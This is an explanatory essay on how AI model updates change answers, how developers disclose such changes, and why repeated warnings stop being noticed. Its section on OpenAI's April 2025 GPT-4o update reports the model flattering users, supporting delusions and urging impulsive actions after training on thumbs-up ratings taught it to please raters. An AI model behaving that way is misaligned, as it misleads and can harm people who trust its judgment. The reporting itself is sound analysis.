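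The size of the loss also depends heavily on the task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3 lost 31 of the 1,196 answers that Qwen2.5 got right, a compatibility of 97.4%. On a multiple-choice test of professional knowledge, it lost 365 of 1,245, a compatibility of 70.7%. Average accuracy still rose by 3.1 points on the mathematics test and 2.1 points on the knowledge test. The same update would therefore resemble the invented update A for a maths pupil but be worse than update B for a person asking factual questions. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

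Sheng and Lu recorded one answer per question, and some of the correct answers that Qwen3 "lost" on the multiple-choice test were surely lucky guesses. To measure how misleading single answers can be, Cacioli compared Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. A test with one answer per question missed 42% of the questions where the results had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise.

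Using the repeated answers, Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 had reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and deteriorated on 10.3%. The average gain was only 1.6 points because the improvements and losses mostly cancelled out. A user could also recognise a pattern in the losses. Llama 3.1 got better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics. Qwen3 got better at economics, physics and psychology but worse at law, although its total number of losses was within what chance could produce. Knowing which subject got worse in one company's update would not have helped anyone predict which got worse in the other's.

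Whether an update helps can depend on how a person asks. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models rate how well passages answered search queries, and compared the ratings with those of human assessors. When the models were asked for a rating directly, exact agreement on one set of passages fell from 55.80% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.63% with GPT-5 Mini. When the models first worked through a list of questions about each passage, agreement on the same set rose from 38.95% to 45.06%.

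With the direct request, 28.0% of ratings went from right to wrong when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct ratings, but it fits their accuracy figures only as a share of all ratings. GPT-4o Mini had rated somewhat more than half of the passages correctly, so GPT-5 Mini got only about half of those right. Smaller updates made fewer correct ratings wrong. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of ratings went from right to wrong.

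### Conversations with no correct answer

All of these studies need an answer key, and nobody has one for comfort after a bereavement or a tactful email.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, tried to measure changes in emotional-support conversations by having AI models score several qualities on a ten-point scale. One was advice restraint, the ability to tell when a person does not want advice. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on this quality, although its average over nine qualities was only 0.32 points lower. A single instruction to listen without trying to solve the problem raised GPT-5's advice restraint score by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level.

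There is little evidence that people would see the same decline. The conversations were with a simulated user, and the AI judges' scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. People also agree poorly with one another about what makes a good supportive conversation. A user who wants practical suggestions may have found GPT-5 an improvement. Whether a model is worse at such conversations therefore depends on what the user wants, and compatibility depends on which users still get it.

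Chatbot users may not even know where their assistant fails. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

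Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. They did not differ significantly by whether the failures had been on easy or hard diagrams (23 cents versus 25). Participants had clearly noticed how often the tool failed, but their average bids do not show whether they had also learned which diagrams to avoid. Anthis and colleagues consider it unclear how far findings from simple accept-or-reject tasks like Marvin's apply to generative AI.

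If chatbot users learn only how often the model fails overall, an update that performs better on average but makes errors in new places does them little harm. Bansal and colleagues' argument applies fully to people who repeat narrow tasks and get quick feedback, such as the office worker with her formulas or a programmer who runs the code. It applies weakly to someone who asks about something different every day.

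### What the argument asks of a notice

For users who do have such habits, an average gain alone is bad guidance. "Now right 85% of the time instead of 80%" encourages people to check less, and with update B that would leave all 120 new errors in place. Like the office worker, these users need to know which subjects got better and which got worse. Cacioli's finding that Llama 3.1 was better overall but worse at physics is close to what such a notice would need.

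Someone has to notice a change in a model's behavior before anyone can tell users about it. Companies and hobbyists who build software on these models seldom check for such changes. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source projects switch models, found that only 4.5% of the relevant change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although 11% of the changes added at least one line of checking code.

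Bansal and colleagues are sceptical about explaining updates to users. They argue that developers may release updates too often for people to keep relearning, and that the changes often can't be summarised in terms a person can understand. The later studies partly support this, since a warning that fitted one user's way of asking would have misled another. When Yu and colleagues had a model classify the new errors in the Gemini Flash family, 31.3% of those under the direct request came from giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. Under the question list, only 1.1% did, and the most common fault was dismissing slightly relevant passages as irrelevant.

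The software also can't reliably flag individual affected answers. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model, and none worked best across tasks and updates. They also sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, which clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of three trials.

If the losses have no pattern that users would recognise, a notice could still give the compatibility score for a broad type of task, so people could tell whether a spot check is worth the effort. If a user rechecked 20 randomly chosen answers of the kind she used to trust, she would find at least one error 96% of the time after update B, but only 40% of the time after update A.

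## What developers tell users now

A notice can name the subjects in which a model got worse only if the developer has measured the loss and is willing to publish it. Release notes, the dated public entries in which a company records its changes, are the natural place to test this third premise. OpenAI is a good test case because in May 2025, after a ChatGPT update went badly wrong, it made specific promises about what it would tell users from then on.

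### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had long found model updates hard to describe. Its release note for a GPT-4o update in August 2024 opened with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then conceded that it couldn't describe the update much better. ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version in experiments, but OpenAI said that measuring and explaining such improvements was itself a research problem.

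The update that caused the trouble went out on 24 and 25 April 2025. In the release note, OpenAI mentioned changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The note listed no drawbacks.

The updated GPT-4o flattered users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and asked when anyone would explain how it differed from day to day. OpenAI later wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.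 About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to please them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how, more generally, a model exploits quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better to them but don't improve.

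Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company had only the testers' impressions, not a measured problem it could report in a release note. It could have disclosed that it was now using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, but few readers would have predicted from this that the model would flatter users.

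By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release notes first mentioned the problem on Tuesday 29 April, in an entry on the reversal.

In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, as it already did for major launches. Near the end of the post, OpenAI says only that it will *try* to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. That wording lets the company decide which changes are meaningful. The developer Willison (2025) took the post to mean that users would finally get release notes.

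### The promises and the later entries

Five weeks later, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. The model release notes have no entry for the deployment, so their readers did not learn of the change until OpenAI reversed it.

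The next day's entry, on ChatGPT's voice mode, was much better because users could learn from it what might get worse and where to listen for it. Under the heading "Known Limitations", OpenAI warned that the update might slightly reduce audio quality, with unexpected variations in tone and pitch that would be more noticeable in some voices. It added that the model still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. On 10 June OpenAI listed the limitations of another new model, o3-pro, which could not generate images or use canvas. As of 18 August 2026, no later entry on that page had a limitations section.

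Between 22 January and 18 August 2026, OpenAI published 15 dated entries in its model release notes. Four concern the retirement of old models, and one concerns the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The other ten announce new or changed models and settings:

| Information in the entry | Entries, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| How the model or its answers differ from before | 8 |
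| A figure for the size of any change | 1 |
| A figure for accuracy or errors | 0 |
| Something removed or reduced | 3 |
| Which subscription plans get the change | 2 |

The only figure in the ten entries is a speed increase of about 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI also credited that model with record scores on "key benchmarks" but did not name the benchmarks in the entry. It based two other changes on user feedback or experiments, but did not give the results. Three entries describe a loss: the removal of canvas, a reduction in thinking time, and the disappearance of an older small model from the menu. None of the ten entries lists a subject or type of question on which answers have become less accurate.

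OpenAI described the changes in tone only as improvements. On 22 January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it made the same model "more measured and grounded". Readers cannot tell whether both changes were improvements or the second corrected an excess in the first, because OpenAI did not mention the January change in the February entry.

The entry for GPT-5.3 Instant, on 3 March, matters more for how much users rely on the model. OpenAI announced more accurate answers and fewer unnecessary caveats. Caveats can prompt users to check an answer, so the change helped users if the model dropped them only from correct answers, but removed a useful warning if it also dropped some from wrong ones. The entry gives no figures to show which happened. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, so any announcement of a new tone would be more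 useful with a figure for accuracy.

OpenAI has a fair record on the first promise in these entries. It announced even a change as subtle as removing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Its record on the second promise is worse, since none of the entries on revised models explains the revision's known limitations. OpenAI does write such warnings for other features. When it added audio uploads in October 2026, it told users in its ChatGPT notes that transcripts might contain errors and that performance might vary between languages.

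### Twenty-five days without an entry

The entry of 4 February 2026, on thinking time, is the most candid of the ten. In it OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally cut thinking time at the Extended level. It also disclosed for the first time that it had deliberately cut the Standard and Light levels on 10 January. Neither the model release notes nor the separate ChatGPT release notes have an entry from that day, so users of those two levels went 25 days with less reasoning and no release note about it. OpenAI reduced Standard again on 3 February and reported that the next day.

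OpenAI did not say how much shorter the thinking had become or whether accuracy had fallen. Users' preference for faster responses is weak evidence that the January reduction did no harm, because users notice extra speed more easily than a wrong answer.

The company also wrote that it periodically adjusts default thinking times and would keep doing so, and that the times are not comparable between models. A person who has learned what the Extended level is good for on one model therefore can't assume it will be good for the same things on the next. In June OpenAI also renamed Standard to Medium and Extended to High, and removed Light.

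### Changes that appear on only one page

OpenAI's model release notes and ChatGPT release notes overlap, but neither is complete. These changes from the same months appear only in the ChatGPT notes:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The "Nerdy" style ends, and its users move to the default personality |
| 9 April and 6 July | New fallback models take over when people reach their usage limits |
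| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant replaces GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for all users |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant changes how it handles advice, planning and shopping |
| 6 August | Plus and Pro users get a revised GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for Free and Go users |

The change of 5 May affected everyone who used ChatGPT's default model, but someone who read only the model notes would have first heard of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, in an entry about its revision. The other page omits the launches of GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, which the model notes include. The two pages also differ by a day on when GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT.

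The mismatch continued in the autumn. Releasebot, a website that collects software companies' release notes, has no entry from the model notes between 18 August and 14 October in its *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. If that copy is complete, the model notes had no entry for GPT-6's arrival in ChatGPT on 7 October. On 29 October they described an update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering, but the ChatGPT notes for that day cover only larger usage allowances.

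In that October entry, OpenAI was unusually clear about who was affected. The update applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers would encounter it only after reaching their message limits, when ChatGPT switches them to another model. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-6 flattered people before or after the update.

The ChatGPT notes are the more obvious page for an ordinary user, but changes to models are hard to find among the app features. On 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol was one of 16 announcements. On 7 August, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT now made better use of information in attached files. This could change how carefully someone checks a summary, but it was fifth in a list of six that began with the formatting of pasted text. By November OpenAI had another page, titled *Mga note ng pag-release* in its Filipino version, covering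 both ChatGPT and the programming interface. The labels on its mid-November entries show the product and whether a feature is generally available or about to end, but no label marks a change in how a model answers.

OpenAI notifies users directly about some other changes. It promised an email to subscribers whose usage allowances would change in September, and an in-product notice to each user who received the June upgrade to ChatGPT's memory. It promised neither in the entries on revised models, though the app may have shown messages that aren't in the notes.

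OpenAI often rolls out a change over several days, so a particular user's assistant may not change on the date of the entry. Someone who notices shorter answers on a Thursday may be seeing the effect of Monday's update, or may have asked a different kind of question.

### An error rate without a starting point

OpenAI gave much more detail about its update of 6 August 2026 in a blog post than in the release note, where it promised "more reliable facts". OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the revised GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna.

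These are large improvements, but a user deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how many errors remain. A 68% reduction would leave errors in about 10 of every 100 such answers if GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 30, but in fewer than 2 if it made errors in 5. OpenAI published neither model's error rate. It also combined the three subjects into one figure, so someone who asks only about medicine can't tell whether the gain was larger or smaller there.

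The comparison also suits only those who had been using GPT-5.5 Instant before the update. Paying users who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol since July needed a comparison with the earlier Sol, which the post doesn't include.

Shorter answers might explain part of the improvement. OpenAI also tuned the new model to give more focused answers, and an answer with fewer factual statements has fewer chances to contain an error. If each statement independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 statements would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰), and an answer with 8 would have a 15% chance. The share of answers containing an error would fall by 55%, even though the individual statements were no more reliable. OpenAI did not publish the number of statements per answer, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from shorter answers.

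The post also prints old and new answers to the same question, which is a good way to show a change in style. A cyclist asks whether they can ride to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant replies with a long list covering rain, wind, temperature and mist. GPT-5.6 Sol replies briefly that there will be no rain but a strong headwind. OpenAI prefers the second answer because it keeps only the details the rider needs.

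But the old answer also warned that a beach hazard notice was in force because of high surf and rip currents, and the new one leaves this out. The warning didn't bear on the question, and many riders would be glad to lose it. But someone who relied on the assistant to mention such hazards unasked would want to know that it now does so less often. A line such as "shorter answers may leave out warnings you did not ask for" would have told them.

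OpenAI published a more useful entry when it replaced ChatGPT's speech-to-text model on 26 June 2026. It named languages in which the new model had improved, including Japanese, Urdu and accented English, and reported at least 10% fewer word errors for the top languages it tested. It also told users that the way they used the feature would not change. Even this entry omits the remaining error rate, but Urdu speakers could learn from it that the change affected them. Dictation is easier to report on than conversation because testers can count the wrong words.

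### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic discloses the system prompts for its Claude apps more fully than other parts of its product. It publishes them with dates, so anyone can see exactly what changed between versions, but readers still have to guess how the answers will differ. Even Anthropic thought the 25-word limit it wrote for Claude Code was a matter of style.

Anthropic has been most specific about losses after something went wrong. In its April 2026 account of the Claude Code complaints, it identified each change, its dates and the products affected, and gave the size of the drop on one test. Users who read this could reconsider work they had done in those weeks, but it came too late to help them work more carefully at the time.

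Google's release notes for its Gemini app have used the headings "What" and "Why" for each entry. In 2025 the entries mostly announced features and new models. Giving the reason for a change helps readers understand it, but the format doesn't require Google to list the tasks on which a new version does worse.

### Fixed versions for programmers

Programmers who build on these models can often avoid surprise changes by requesting a snapshot. OpenAI puts a date in many snapshot names. For example, "gpt-4-0613", which Chen and colleagues tested on prime numbers, is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 23 October 2026 as that version's shutdown date. A company could therefore keep using it for more than three years while ChatGPT users moved through many successors.

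Most snapshots do not last that long. The same notice lists 18 model names that would stop working on 23 July 2026, including a small voice model dated October 2025. A snapshot lets a programmer postpone an update and test the replacement first, but the programmer must eventually switch.

OpenAI also offers model names that always point to a recent version, such as "chatgpt-4o-latest". In March 2025 it released an improved GPT-4o in ChatGPT and under that name on the same day, and planned to release a dated version in the following weeks. ChatGPT users could not stay on a fixed version.

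Whether a dated model name always refers to the same model depends on the provider. Anthropic's developer documentation describes models with the same snapshot date as identical and unchanging. In May 2025, however, Google announced that the name of its March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included the date 03-25, would now point to the May version, and told developers that they didn't need to do anything. Anyone who had chosen the dated name to keep the model fixed got a new one.

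When a model's name changes, ChatGPT subscribers can compare the old and new versions for a time. After GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep using GPT-5.3 Instant for three months and try the same question on both. Free users had no such period. OpenAI's entries for revisions that kept the same name, such as those of 28 May and 24 June, mention no way to go back to the earlier version.

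### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document, published with a model, that states the model's uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. They also asked developers to state how each version differs from the previous ones. One of their two worked examples compared how two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity treated comments that mention particular groups.

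That example is close to what a user of an updated assistant needs, but companies have since developed the format into longer, safety-focused system cards, which mostly report tests for dangerous abilities and harmful answers. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it publishes them for "big new launches", so a revision under an old name may not have its own card. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the card for o3, since both used the same underlying model. But it did cover the August 2026 revision of GPT-5.6 Sol in a system card, where it described new protections for users under 18.

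Recent cards compare versions to some extent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, list the new model's benchmark scores beside those of older models. Such a table shows whether the average on a mathematics test went up, but not how many questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Xu and Wu had to work out figures of this kind themselves. The developers could publish them, since they run both versions on the same tests.

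### A design guideline and the law

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld and colleagues at Microsoft, gives designers 18 recommendations, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 AI products before publication. The last is to notify users about changes, which the researchers explain as telling people when a system adds or updates its capabilities. Another is to update cautiously and limit disruptive changes. The notification guideline does not mention abilities that get worse, so a developer could follow it and still announce only improvements.

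Legal duties are stronger, but most concern information other than changes in a model's behaviour. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must also give the organisations that use them instructions covering accuracy and any changes planned in advance. Neither rule requires a company to tell ordinary users that its chatbot's answers have changed.

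California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) comes closer. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it does not have to compare the model with the earlier version. A 2024 California law on training data defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance. That definition covers many of the updates above, but the law only requires the developer to publish information about the training data.

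The closest match is the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and digital services, which predates ChatGPT. It covers consumers who pay and, in most cases, those who provide personal data instead. Article 19 applies when a company changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. The company must have a valid reason stated in the contract, charge nothing extra, and inform the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the company must give notice reasonably in advance in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

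On a plain reading, this could cover an update that makes a paid assistant noticeably worse at something its subscribers use it for, but it would be difficult to apply. A subscriber would have to show that the service had changed and that the change did more than minor harm, and the company could reply that the update only maintained the service it had promised. The duty to warn in advance also works only if the company knows about the harm, and OpenAI did not know in April 2025 that it was about to release a model that flattered users.

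## Why repeated warnings stop being seen

After a provider has measured a loss and reported it in a notice inside the product, users have to see the notice, which is the fourth premise. They may overlook it even when it is on the screen, because people pay less and less attention to things they have seen before. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have long studied why people click through warnings.

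### Habituation, fatigue and choice

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway may stop noticing the trains after a few weeks but still jump at the doorbell. Habituation differs in this way from tiredness, which would weaken the response to both.

People also ignore warnings on purpose. A user who has read ten update notices and found nothing that affected her work has a good reason to skip the eleventh. Security researchers call it the "crying wolf" effect when people disregard a warning because the danger never arrives. These users look the same to the provider as users who have stopped noticing the notices, because both close the box without reading it. A new design can help users who have stopped noticing, but it won't help those who have decided the notices are useless unless the notices also become more useful.

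*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a process of comparison. When people first see a warning, the brain stores a model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the brain responds less and the person relies on memory instead of looking closely, but if they differ, attention returns. Like other memories, the stored model fades when the warning is absent, so after a day's break the warning seems slightly new and regains some attention.

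In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically when people saw a warning for only the second time.

### Five days in a scanner

Vance and colleagues followed habituation over a working week by scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their eye movements at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 40 security warnings, each shown four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed at every showing, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and some were new each day so that the researchers could tell habituation from tiredness.

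As the warnings repeated, activity in the visual areas of the brain fell, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the image, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The researchers estimated that each further showing of a warning on the same day reduced the number of eye stops by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. With rest, people had regained an average of 0.37 by the next day, only about half of the loss.

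### Three weeks in an app store

People may recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it, so fewer eye movements do not prove that they behave less safely. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment with an Android app store they had built but presented as somebody else's. Students installed and ranked three apps from it on their own phones every weekday for three weeks.

Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested one of these four, and tested the students on the list before the study began. They also warned that students who reviewed too many risky apps might lose their course credit.

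The analysis covers 102 students, who saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 each per weekday. Of those warnings, 2,695 contained a risky permission. For 55 students, only the listed permissions changed between warnings. For the other 47, the design also varied, across 16 versions.

Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, students with the fixed design refused 55% and students with the varied design refused 76%. The students still cared about the permissions. In a survey afterwards, they rated their concern at 6.03 out of 7 for the risky ones and 1.97 for the harmless ones.

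"Crying wolf" could explain part of the decline, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet refusals fell much less with the varied design. That is a good argument that habituation caused the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't explain the varied group's 11-point drop, which could reflect slower habituation, students learning that the warnings were empty, or impatience to finish the daily task.

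The researchers also made four predictions about recovery after a day or more without warnings:

| Prediction | Eye tracking | Brain imaging | Field study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response partly recovers | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| It recovers more if the design varies | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Recovery gets weaker over successive days | Supported | Failed | Failed |
| Varying the design slows that weakening | Failed | Failed | Failed |

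The evidence for two of these successes is weak. In the field study, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break, but this result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The eye-tracking result supporting the third prediction has a test value of 2.64, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

Varying the design of warnings slowed the loss of attention while they kept coming, but it did not help attention return after a break. If update notices are weeks apart, the gap between them may restore more attention than a new design would. How much a gap that long helps is unknown, because neither experiment scheduled a break longer than a weekend.

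### A new message in a familiar box

An update notice usually puts new words in a box that users have seen before. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested nearly the same situation in *Your Attention Please* (2013). They asked Mechanical Turk workers to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. A line in the box showed how many they had dismissed, and only the "yes" button worked.

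After 150 seconds, the line changed to tell workers to press "no" to finish the study early, and the "no" button started working. Workers got the same pay either way, so anyone who read the line could save time by obeying it. With the plain dialog, only 14% pressed "no" the first time the new text appeared, and 61% never did, even though the dialog kept coming back and the instruction later switched to capital letters.

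Workers in one group saw the plain box only 22 times before the change, and they did no better (13%). Everyone in this first study had seen many repetitions, so the researchers could not tell how much the repetition had reduced attention. They repeated the experiment with groups that saw fewer boxes beforehand. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) reports that heavier repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third.

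The students who saw the fixed design in the app-store study had the same problem. The permissions in their warning changed from app to app, but the design stayed the same, and the students increasingly missed or disregarded the dangerous permissions. An AI provider that announces every update in the same "What's new" window should expect something similar. If five notices in a row are about friendlier replies or a new button, and the sixth is about the assistant becoming less reliable on tax dates, users won't be able to tell the sixth from the others without reading it.

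Making the new text more visible barely helped. Yellow text on a black background raised the share of people who responded at once to only 15%, or 19% after the shorter run of 22 boxes. The same colours had done surprisingly well in the researchers' first experiment, where people saw them only once.

Designs that made people wait or do something worked much better, with between 43% and 73% of workers responding the first time. Making people type out the text in the line worked best, and making them sweep the mouse across it reached 58%. In the 2014 study, two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text worked as well after many repetitions as after few.

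These figures probably overstate the problem for a chat window. Chat users don't dismiss update notices continuously for two and a half minutes, and the workers had no reason to expect the counter to contain anything important. The advantage of the slower designs may also be overstated. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that workers who found them annoying had more reason to try the "no" button as soon as it became active.

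### Rare notices on a crowded screen

Update notices are much rarer than the warnings in any of these experiments. Each student in the app-store study saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. At two notices a month, roughly the pace of OpenAI's model release notes in 2026, a user would need about three years to see that many. Based on frequency alone, users should habituate to update notices slowly, and the long gaps between notices should give them time to recover from habituation.

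But users can habituate to an update notice without seeing it many times, because habituation can spread from one stimulus to others that look like it. Psychologists call this generalisation. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested it with 600 people who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue".

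At one point a different message replaced the score box. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes, and the other half saw it after 14 score boxes. For most participants the message was one of four imitation Firefox browser messages, some of which looked much like the score box. The rest saw a picture of a duck.

The message most like the score box was a request for the user's location. Based on the odds published in the paper, about 25% of people accepted it when it came first and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a request to install a browser extension, which also looked similar, rose from about 25% to 39%, though this increase was barely significant on a one-sided test. Acceptance did not rise for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small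 programs that can carry malware).

People responded to the duck no faster after 14 score boxes than after none, which makes general tiredness or haste an unlikely explanation. The reaction times are less clear-cut than the acceptance rates, because people also became faster at dismissing the message about saving a program, even though it looked different. The paper treats this change as no different from zero, but its own p-value (0.021) is evidence against that.

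This is the most important result for update notices, because an AI app shows many other messages that they can resemble. A line such as "can make mistakes" may stay on the screen all day, and the same app may show offers, usage limits and tips for new features. Vance and colleagues cite a study of 40,191 Android users who received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day. A notice that appears twice a month will seem familiar if it has the same shape, colours and "Got it" button as a box that appears every morning.

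### Experiments with AI disclaimers

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on AI disclaimers give only indirect evidence about habituation, because they did not compare people who had seen the same disclaimer a few times with people who had seen it often. They do suggest that a general disclaimer can fail even when it is new.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their personal lives with a chatbot set up to take their side. The warning banners stayed above the chat throughout. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A more specific banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It slightly lowered their trust (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of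 trust), but they were just as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, each participant had only one conversation, so repetition within the study can't explain why the basic banner failed. It more probably failed because it gave participants no new information. Even among those who saw no label, 98% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

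In the same experiment, 150 of the 509 people who saw no label (29.5%) reported that they had seen one. Some were surely guessing, but the finding fits the idea that people fill in familiar parts of a screen from memory. A provider therefore can't measure whether users saw a notice just by asking them. It would also have to ask people who never got the notice the same question and compare the answers.

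A small survey in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) has a similar oddity. Its 52 respondents rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, and gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had no disclaimer. Texts with a disclaimer scored between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on its position and boldness, and these differences were not significant. Todkar attributes the weak effect partly to habituation, but did not vary how often respondents saw a disclaimer. The preprint *Always Check Important Information!* (2025) likewise found, in three experiments, that the type of disclaimer did not change how people perceived AI-written scientific text.

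*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field study of repeated AI warnings. For two weeks, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude ran a browser extension in which a second AI model checked every reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence or flattery. In the first week, the extension only recorded its findings. In the second, it showed a coloured label under each reply, which users could click for an explanation. It flagged about 44% of replies, or roughly five per person per day, close to the rate in the app-store study.

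Nearly everyone (44 of 45) agreed the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour hardly changed. People asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies when the flag was hidden and 10.8% when it was visible, a difference that could easily be chance. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

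Habituation is a doubtful explanation because Elangovan and colleagues did not test whether responses faded during the week. They also paid participants up to $40 for rating the warnings, which gave participants an unusual reason to keep looking at them. People may have noticed the warnings and decided to carry on, or checked the answer somewhere the extension could not record.

Some participants also felt more comfortable trusting replies that had no flag. Update notices could have the same effect. Users who expect to hear about every important change may take a month without a notice to mean that nothing important has changed.

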